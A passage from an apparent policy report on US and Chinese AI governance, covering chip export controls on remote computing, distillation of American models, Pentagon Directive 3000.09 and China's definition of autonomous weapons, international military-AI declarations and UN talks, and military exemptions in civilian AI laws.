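| 1,000 H100s to the start-up | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s to the start-up's Singapore subsidiary | 15.8 million | Yes, because the parent is Chinese |
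| 400 H100s at each of two sites that share the work | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s to the start-up and 400 to another Chinese firm, at one site | 12.7 million | Apparently, because the rule seems to count such customers together |

If the total is over the threshold, the Malaysian company needs a licence even though it imported the chips legally. The control also applies to a later change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company that was already providing such a service has 90 days to get a licence. Even the 700-chip deal might need a licence if the start-up is the data centre's main user, because BIS now interprets a 2023 control as covering such cases. Under the new rule, the start-up could rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without a licence, since those chips have not left the United States.

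The threshold leaves a developer enough computing power to test a frontier model, but little for training one. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP allows 750,000 trillion operations a second. Even at full speed, a developer would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which a 2025 American rule would have controlled a model. Most safety tests need far less computing than that. A Chinese developer could therefore still test its next model abroad even if it could no longer train it there.

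### What Congress may add

Congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to add three more chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of the H200. Lau and colleagues say an updated version of the act would make the ban permanent. The act would also restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be trackable after export, and the Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking equipment.

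The chip industry had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips. Tracking could eventually help with safety too, because any agreement to limit large training runs would need reliable information about where the chips are.

The bills had been in Congress for months when a November scandal gave them new momentum. The scandal concerned Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. Fear of China's military therefore does not fully explain the bills' timing.

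### Limits on Chinese models

In June 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. The department relied on the supply chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin warned that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government can demand it. That is a good reason to avoid the company's online service, but a weaker reason to avoid running a copy of the model on an agency's own servers.

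The Republican chairmen of two House committees want to ban all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the administration has discussed a milder measure that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

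The House Homeland Security Committee supports its case by citing an attack on several large South Korean banks, in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack shows that the model can be dangerous, but a ban on using it would not have protected the banks, because the attacker, not the banks, chose the model.

The proposed bans also give Chinese developers no reason to improve their safeguards, because the bans would apply to their models however thoroughly they were tested. Requiring a safety test for every model used in a power station or hospital would also guard against unsafe American models, but it would not resolve concerns about Beijing's influence over developers.

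### Action against distillation

Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's answers. It attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but by November the US government had not punished any Chinese AI company. Most of the resistance has therefore come from American developers that detect and block the queries.

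Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that distillation alone could not explain K3's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. That does not rule out that distillation helped. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs harder to copy.

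Distillation matters for safety because a distilled copy can gain a model's skills without its filters and monitoring. To catch distillation, a company has to look for groups of accounts that act together, which can also help it find criminals. Rivalry with China may have made such monitoring more urgent, but any company would want to stop a competitor from copying its product.

### China's countermeasures

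In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by listed companies. China responded on 9 October by restricting exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, which the United States needed. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both governments suspended their measures, the American one until 9 November 2026, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). China apparently used its trade leverage to win a pause in a security control without having to discuss AI safety.

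China is replacing American chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models as well. If it stopped companies from publishing the weights, the models would be harder for criminals to obtain and alter, but also harder for foreign researchers to test.

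### Whether the controls buy time

Supporters of the controls hope that slowing China gives American developers more time to make their models safe and governments more time to prepare. Their best evidence comes from Moonshot, which released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Computing in China could not make up the shortfall, and the person estimated that K4 might not appear until about mid-2027.

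*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Reuters story carried by The Business Times, also reports that Zhipu missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because defences against distillation had improved. It adds that the new chip rule could delay the model until 2027.

The Moonshot figure is a forecast for an extreme case. The rule allows licences and smaller rentals, and Moonshot has been looking for computing in Europe. Moonshot's record before November doesn't show how well a strict control would work, because Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad. K3 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in early assessments, but was still behind the best American models.

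A delay would help most with dangerous abilities in open-weight models. Zhipu published a model with advanced hacking skills about five months after Anthropic had withheld a comparable one. Another six months would have more than doubled the time that banks and software companies had to fix security flaws before anyone could download such a model. These companies would have benefited even if American developers had spent the extra time building more capable models as fast as they could.

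Chip shortages may encourage companies to publish their models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers two days after launching K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them (Liu, *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, 2026). A company in that position can publish the weights and let customers run the model on their own chips. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, attributes about a quarter of Beijing's tolerance for open release to this shortage and the rest to a failure to see the risks. If he is right, chip controls reduce the number of powerful Chinese models but make those models more likely to run without their developers' filters and monitoring.

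### Whether shortages weaken testing and split standards

There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer skipped a safety test because it lacked chips. A company that is turning away customers does have a reason to cut tests, since it could sell time on the chips they use. Weak testing rules are another likely reason for some Chinese models' poor safety results. Testing usually needs much less computing than training, so a company's priorities and staff probably matter more than its supply of chips.

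A longer gap between models does not necessarily mean more testing. The delays at Moonshot and Zhipu come from a lack of computing power and training data, so either company might release its next model as soon as training ends.

Chip shortages have made Chinese developers more efficient. Moonshot built Mooncake, its own software for running trained models, because it did not have enough chips. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models roughly three or four times as large. Such efficiency gains weaken the export controls. Gains in training efficiency would also weaken any safety rule that applies only above a certain amount of training computation.

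The Townhall article bases its argument about standards on what happened with satellites. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. The former congressman who wrote the article voted for that law and now fears that chip controls will have the same effect. Huawei's growth fits his argument, but the Chinese government also presses companies to buy domestic chips, so the controls are not the only cause.

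He is concerned about American sales, but a split could also make safety agreements harder to enforce. American tracking software cannot locate Huawei chips, so inspectors checking a limit on training would need separate access to China's hardware. The two countries have no such agreement, so this problem is still hypothetical.

### Whether military value closes off civilian research

Some researchers also worry that governments will restrict AI science itself. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) note that autonomous weapons use much the same machine learning as civilian robots. They argue that once armies depend on these weapons, governments will treat machine learning as a critical defence technology and restrict visas, travel and publication, as they did with nuclear scientists. In *Military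 AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) add that controls on software and algorithms are likely to follow those on hardware.

The 2024 paper argues that such restrictions would harm research without stopping the weapons, because the knowledge has already spread and a drone doesn't need a powerful chip. It compares one American drone's onboard computer, which performs 100 trillion operations a second, with an export threshold of 4,800. But the threshold is measured in total processing performance (TPP), which also accounts for the number of bits per operation. At 8 bits per operation, the computer's TPP is about 800, a sixth of the threshold rather than a forty-eighth. This is still well below the threshold, so the paper's point about drone chips holds.

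Events since then have partly supported the prediction about models. In January 2025 BIS created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the requirement and formally withdrew it in November 2026, although in June 2026 the administration had made Anthropic temporarily suspend two models abroad. The new chip rule also covers large-scale remote computing used to train models that go to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

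The prediction about publication has been less accurate. There is no public sign of a general US rule requiring civilian AI researchers to get approval before publishing. The 2025 rule covered only closed weights, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing the weights. Chinese companies still release powerful models openly, although Beijing may change that.

Visas are a weaker test, because the United States had already barred some Chinese researchers when the 2024 paper appeared. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who went on to lead China's rocket programme. His case shows how an expulsion can backfire, but there is little public evidence on whether AI's military value has led to more visa refusals since 2024.

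Collaboration has become riskier but continues. The United States has blacklisted several major Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons and has placed Zhipu on its Entity List, so foreign partners have to check what they may share. Yet Zhipu signed the same safety commitments as Western companies in Seoul in 2024, and foreign AI specialists were still visiting Chinese developers in May 2026.

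American agencies classify their methods for testing models that have advanced hacking skills, so Chinese developers cannot use those methods to check their own models. Other safety information still circulates, including the NSA's advice on uncontrolled agents and the test results discussed in China's latest safety framework.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected autonomous weapons to lead to restrictions, but American officials have imposed them mostly because of concerns about large models, hacking, and the copying of American technology. Both military value and commercial rivalry contribute to these concerns.

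### Countries bound by rules they did not make

Much of the burden of American controls falls on countries outside the US-China rivalry. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that they will be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports, so a Malaysian company may need a licence for its data centre when an American company operating nearby does not.

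The BIS rule's effects came quickly. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, the Financial Times reported on 26 November. Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal to use chips in Indonesia, according to The Information. BIS has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose chip imports and power use. Malaysia's trade minister announced this shortly before BIS released the rule, so the release did not cause the decision, though American pressure may have contributed.

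American controls can also apply to goods made entirely abroad if the maker used certain American technology. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million for supplying Huawei with foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The Match Act would go further by having American officials negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, would need American permission even to service some machines there.

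In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A country that fails to get an American licence therefore also faces a legal risk if it buys from Huawei instead.

Friendly governments can get better terms on chips. The abandoned 2025 rule would have capped chip imports by countries such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (Hughes Hubbard, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security instead let the Emirati government and some companies receive advanced chips without a licence. In its announcement, the bureau praised the Emirates' support for Operation Epic Fury and noted their promise to invest in American data centres.

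The United States could demand safety testing abroad in return for access to chips, but it has not used the November rule to do so. The rule requires foreign data centres to find out who owns their customers, but not whether those customers test their models.

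## Whether US and Chinese military rules become international rules

The US government can make a Malaysian data centre follow an American chip rule, but its rules on weapons become international only if other governments agree to them. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, has the best chance of any American rule. It dates from 2012, so other governments have had years to copy it, and the Pentagon has openly tried to spread its approach. The Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI include working with allies "to advance global norms grounded in shared values", according to KJZZ.

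### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if someone can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A weapon instructed to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because that instruction is too general to count as selecting a target.

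US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 version of the directive, like the 2012 original, did not explain this phrase.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. The officials must also see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

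The weapon undergoes a second review before it enters service, with the head of acquisition taking the research chief's place. The three officials check the results of tests in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon. They also confirm that trained operators can understand the controls and deactivate the weapon's functions. Later software changes require further testing.

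The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes the research chief responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews, and neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through the process, seven years after it began. Either no proposed weapon had required review, or the ones that did had received waivers.

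Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons, said it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). A country that copied the directive would therefore adopt a procedure for approving autonomous weapons but would not have to give any up.

### The overdue update and the new targeting doctrine

Memorandum 11 required the Pentagon to update the directive and also requires a review every year. By early December, three months after the deadline for the update, the Pentagon had not published it, so the 2023 version is the latest one that other governments can read. Because the directive is only a policy, Hegseth can rewrite it without Congress unless the Senate's proposed rules on autonomous weapons become law.

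The Pentagon has not announced what it will change. Senator Ruben Gallego worried in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid update could shorten testing or leave commanders less able to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the definitions without replacing them.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends a larger change, which is to treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The directive currently excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that selected a thousand targets for human pilots might avoid the senior reviews that a single drone selecting its own target would need. The broader definition could bring some commercial AI models into the weapons review for the first time.

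The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg saw the document and reported on it in a story carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes today's systems as having a "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

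Today, an analyst might ask a program to check a suspicious building. In the future system, the program might find the building and assign a drone to it while an officer watched, ready to intervene. The protection the officer provides would depend on how many such decisions he had to watch at once.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement is compatible with the new chapter, which describes what the armed forces may do later.

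The doctrine is consistent with the directive, which has always allowed autonomous weapons. But the doctrine would be a poor template for regulation because its only public edition dates from 2018.

### China's definition, applied to one drone

China set out its own definition in a 2022 working paper for the UN weapons talks. It proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have five features. They are lethal, operate without any human control during the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately whatever the situation, and learn by themselves in ways that can expand their abilities beyond what people expected. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the law of war and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

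Suppose an army has a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The army wants to destroy enemy tanks of a certain model in a ten-kilometre square within the next 30 minutes. The table applies both definitions to four versions of the drone. It follows the usual reading that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable.

| Version of the drone | Directive 3000.09 | China's 2022 paper |
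|---|---|---|
| An operator selects one column of tanks, the drone homes in on it, and the operator can call it off | Semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review | Acceptable |
| It attacks any tank of that model in the square, and an operator can call it off | Autonomous, so it needs both senior reviews | Acceptable |
| It does the same without a radio link | Autonomous; it might pass the reviews if it stops itself at the limits of time and area | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
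| It attacks anyone it finds, nobody can stop it, and it learns to extend its own mission | It should fail the reviews | Unacceptable |

The drone without a radio link falls between China's two categories. It is not "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it, and it is not "unacceptable", because it attacks only one kind of tank and does not learn. Armies have a strong reason to want such drones, because an enemy can jam a radio link. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack.

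China could support a ban on the weapons it classes as unacceptable without losing much, since few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might attack their own soldiers, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The American directive covers far more weapons than China's definition, but it lets officials approve them. China has no public equivalent of the directive's reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how the PLA decides whether a weapon is acceptable.

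### How American wording reached the Political Declaration

In February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of voluntary measures for governments. The Pentagon's news service described its purpose as building "strong norms" (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*).

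The declaration shares some unusual wording with the directive. Both call for military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". The directive requires new tests after software changes to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", and the declaration uses the same phrase for systems that keep learning. The declaration also calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control", according to the text reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. These matches are strong evidence of copying, but the American government wrote both documents.

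Other governments then endorsed a weaker version. The February text included the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The revised text of November 2023 replaced this with "appropriate care" and dropped a sentence about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The directive requires two rounds of approval by named officials, but the revised text includes only a general duty for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses.

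In November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration. By March 2024, 54 had, and 161 people from 60 countries had attended the first meeting about putting it into practice, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The list published by the U.S. State Department (2023) includes American allies such as Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which may have wanted to please Washington. It also includes Libya, Malawi and Singapore, which have no defence treaty with the United States. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration.

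States can easily endorse the declaration because it has no inspections or penalties. A national policy that followed the directive would be better evidence of influence, but even close allies have chosen their own words. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, found three different policy formulas among Australia's military partners. Britain's policy is to keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which is about as vague as the American phrase but worded differently.

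The directive's definition may have spread further than its rules. International law has no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. ASIL's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* says it is usually described as a weapon that, once activated, will "select targets and apply force without human intervention". This closely resembles the American definition of 2012, but it is also an obvious way to describe such a weapon, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of the directive's influence than the phrases in the declaration.

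### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and South Korea and Spain hosted the next two. Each summit produced a voluntary declaration. The table's totals for the first two are approximate and come from RSIS (2026). The total for the third is a count of the states listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

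| Summit | Declaration | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

American wording is easiest to find in the Seoul text, which calls for measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force". "Judgment" matches the directive, while supporters of stricter rules prefer "control". The text also calls for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. That phrase comes from 2022 American nuclear policy. Washington included it in the February version of its Political Declaration but had removed it before Seoul.

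By the third summit, the United States had stopped endorsing these texts. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that tensions between Washington and its European allies also made some other countries hesitant to sign. Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea still endorsed the declaration. The process can therefore continue without the United States, which supplied some of its language, though a declaration on military AI has less practical value if the two strongest AI powers do not endorse it.

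### The UN weapons talks

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reported that the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, called for separate consultations in New York. The vote was 166 to 3, with Russia voting against.

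In September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva finished a list of elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch welcomed several of them in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The list describes these weapons, would restrict those that cannot comply with international law, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment.

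Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, complained that Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text. They removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to the design and development of weapons. They also narrowed the legal standard from all international law to the law of armed conflict. That leaves out human rights law, which matters when police use a weapon outside a war.

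American and Russian diplomats also deleted a requirement for a person to check targets selected by AI before a strike, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of the same investigation, reports that they made the changes in about 15 hours on the last day. The American and Russian delegations each had around ten lawyers, almost twice as many as other countries, and small delegations could not keep up with the amendments.

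Some of the deleted terms are in the Pentagon's own directive. It requires technology that is "explainable by relevant personnel", lists traceability and reliability among its principles, and covers weapons from design to use. It does not require a person to check each target, so the American diplomats' position on that point was consistent with the directive.

The United States probably opposed the other terms because the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own policy, whereas changing a treaty would require other governments' consent. The experts' text was only advisory, but it could have become the basis for a binding agreement. The United States promoted its principles as voluntary norms in 2023, then resisted some of them when they might have become law.

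The convention's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and nearly 100 countries wanted binding ones quickly. Mother Jones reported that the United States, Israel and Russia opposed this.

The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that they left open whether it would be legally binding. This is some progress, since governments had discussed the subject for more than a decade without agreeing to draft rules. But decisions still require consensus, so the countries that opposed binding rules in November can block them in 2028.

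China's position is less clear. Its officials have said they support a binding agreement "when conditions are mature", but its 2022 definition would limit any ban to very few weapons. Human Rights Watch did not name China among the states that weakened the September text, though China had little need to object in public while the United States and Russia were doing so.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus process, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. The United States, China and Russia stayed out of the landmine treaty that followed. A treaty reached this way might still discourage the use of autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the countries building the most advanced ones.

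### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

China had declined to endorse the Seoul declaration two months earlier. That declaration's wording on nuclear weapons was broader than the Lima statement's because it covered actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. The Lima statement still allows an AI system to analyse satellite data and warn a president that missiles are on the way. A false warning could lead to a nuclear launch even if a human makes the final decision. China's reason for not endorsing the Seoul declaration is not public, so this difference may not explain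 its choice.

Both leaders could easily accept the Lima statement because neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and keeping a human in charge was already American policy. The statement also requires no inspections and has no legal force. It does not bind Trump, whose Memorandum 11 omits a similar rule that Biden had set for American agencies.

The Straits Times reported that American and Chinese negotiators planned to meet in New York in September 2026 to discuss AI and other issues. The United States did not soften its public position. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States completely rejected any globalist scheme to control AI, and in November American diplomats opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

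The Lima statement shows that the two governments can agree on a limit when neither has to give anything up. They might also agree to ban a drone that attacks anyone it finds, cannot be stopped and learns to extend its own mission, because China's definition and the American reviews would both rule it out. Such a ban would be worth having but would change little. The drone without a radio link is a better test of whether wider limits are possible, since both armies have reasons to want it and neither government has offered to give it up.

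### What the rules mean for companies

None of these rules binds an AI company directly. Directive 3000.09 applies to the Pentagon's own organisations. The Political Declaration applies mainly to governments, according to AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The summit declarations are promises by states.

The directive affects companies through contracts. A firm selling an autonomous drone has to supply controls that operators understand and software that the Pentagon can quickly reprogram, or the drone should not pass its reviews. These duties apply to the weapon and do not require the firm to change a civilian model. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, although hacking is one of the military tasks that a general-purpose model can do with the least adaptation.

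A binding UN agreement could go further if member states had to pass laws regulating companies in their territory. The September changes make that less likely, because companies do most of their work during design and development. A treaty that covered only the use of weapons would apply to the army that launched a drone but leave the company that trained the drone's targeting software to national law.

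## Whether other countries' civilian AI laws follow either power

No weapons treaty covers development, so AI companies' legal duties come mainly from national and European law. An American or Chinese rule can enter that law if a government copies the text or a stronger state presses for a change. It can also affect people abroad without changing their law, because their businesses depend on a supplier that must obey its own government.

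### Copying, pressure and dependence

The best example of copying is South Korea's use of an American threshold for training compute. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but South Korea chose the same number for its AI Basic Act, which took effect a year later and puts safety duties on developers of the largest models. It could have chosen the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ instead. Korean officials may have taken the figure from California's 2025 law on frontier models, which also uses it. Either way, the figure comes from a US civilian reporting rule that rested on national security powers, not from the Pentagon.

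There is no clear public case of American or Chinese pressure changing another country's AI safety law. The nearest documented case is Canada's digital services tax. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025, and Canada dropped it two days later to restart the talks. Earlier that year, the Guardian reported that British ministers had delayed an AI bill to align themselves with Trump's administration. The story relied on unnamed sources and described no American demand, so the ministers may have acted on a guess about what Washington wanted.

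Other countries' dependence on American models is easier to show than American influence on their laws. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that Indian developers lost access to two Anthropic models overnight in June 2026, when the Trump administration made the company suspend them abroad, although India had not changed any law. SecurityWeek reported that French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American admission that frontier models could be dangerous but criticised the order as nationalist.

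Developers find it hard to remove the official political guidance in Chinese models, so a Kenyan company that builds on one may import some of China's content rules even if Kenya adopts none of them.

American security programmes have also provoked foreign laws that work against them. In *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals*, Ball (2026) argues that Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance spurred the EU to pass laws regulating large technology companies. Meta estimated that complying with one of these laws, the Digital Markets Act, took 590,000 engineer hours. That law mainly concerns market power, so its link to Snowden is weak. The leaks are much more clearly linked to a 2015 ruling in which the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because American agencies had such wide access to the data.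 Ball expects European regulators to have noticed that Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protects only Americans.

### The national security exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an AI convention the same year. That convention does not cover matters "relating to national defence". Countries may also exempt national security work from it, but that work must still respect international law, including human rights law.

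| Law | Treatment of military and security AI | Duties on companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security | Binding, with fines |
| Council of Europe convention | Defence excluded; national security optional | Only through each country's own law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Excluded if developed and used only for defence or national security | Binding, with small fines |
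| Japan's 2025 AI promotion law | Names security as a reason to develop AI | A duty to cooperate, with no fines |
| Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026 | Excluded if used only for defence, security or cryptography | Binding |

Japan's law hardly needs an exemption because it imposes so few requirements. In the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, the scope of the exemption depends heavily on the word "exclusively" or "only", because companies sell many models to both military and civilian customers.

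Suppose a European company builds a camera system that picks out known saboteurs near army bases. The AI Act does not apply while only the army uses it. If a football club then buys the system to spot banned fans, the company must meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems once those take effect. Even brief civilian use triggers this duty, Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. If the company sells to both customers from the start, the product must comply from then on, although the Act still does not govern the army's use of it.

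Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi thinks checking a system when it is sold for civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected data and trained the model. Some of the data may be classified. Gambula replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Meeting those standards may well show that a facial recognition camera works in fog, but it is less likely to show whether the company had a lawful basis for using the faces in its training data.

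The EU AI Act's military exemption does not cover the model OpenAI sells to Europeans, even though the company has a Pentagon contract. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that offer the largest general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A separate version that only American forces use would be exempt, so the Act gives companies another reason to keep military changes out of their public models.

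Neither the United States nor China appears to have caused the European exemption. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already left out systems for exclusively military purposes. The United States had no general AI law to copy, and China's rules on generative AI came two years later. Under the EU treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the EU's 1995 data protection law had already excluded defence and state security. The Council of Europe's sentence on defence is almost identical to one in its 1949 founding statute.

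American diplomats helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention, and they may have wanted a wide exemption for national security. European governments also wanted to protect their own security services, so American influence would at most have reinforced a position they already held. South Korea and Vietnam wrote their exemptions after the EU had published its own. They may have borrowed from it, but both have large armies and a hostile or much stronger neighbour, which gave them reason enough to exempt their armed forces without a European example.

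### Why the EU is loosening some of its rules

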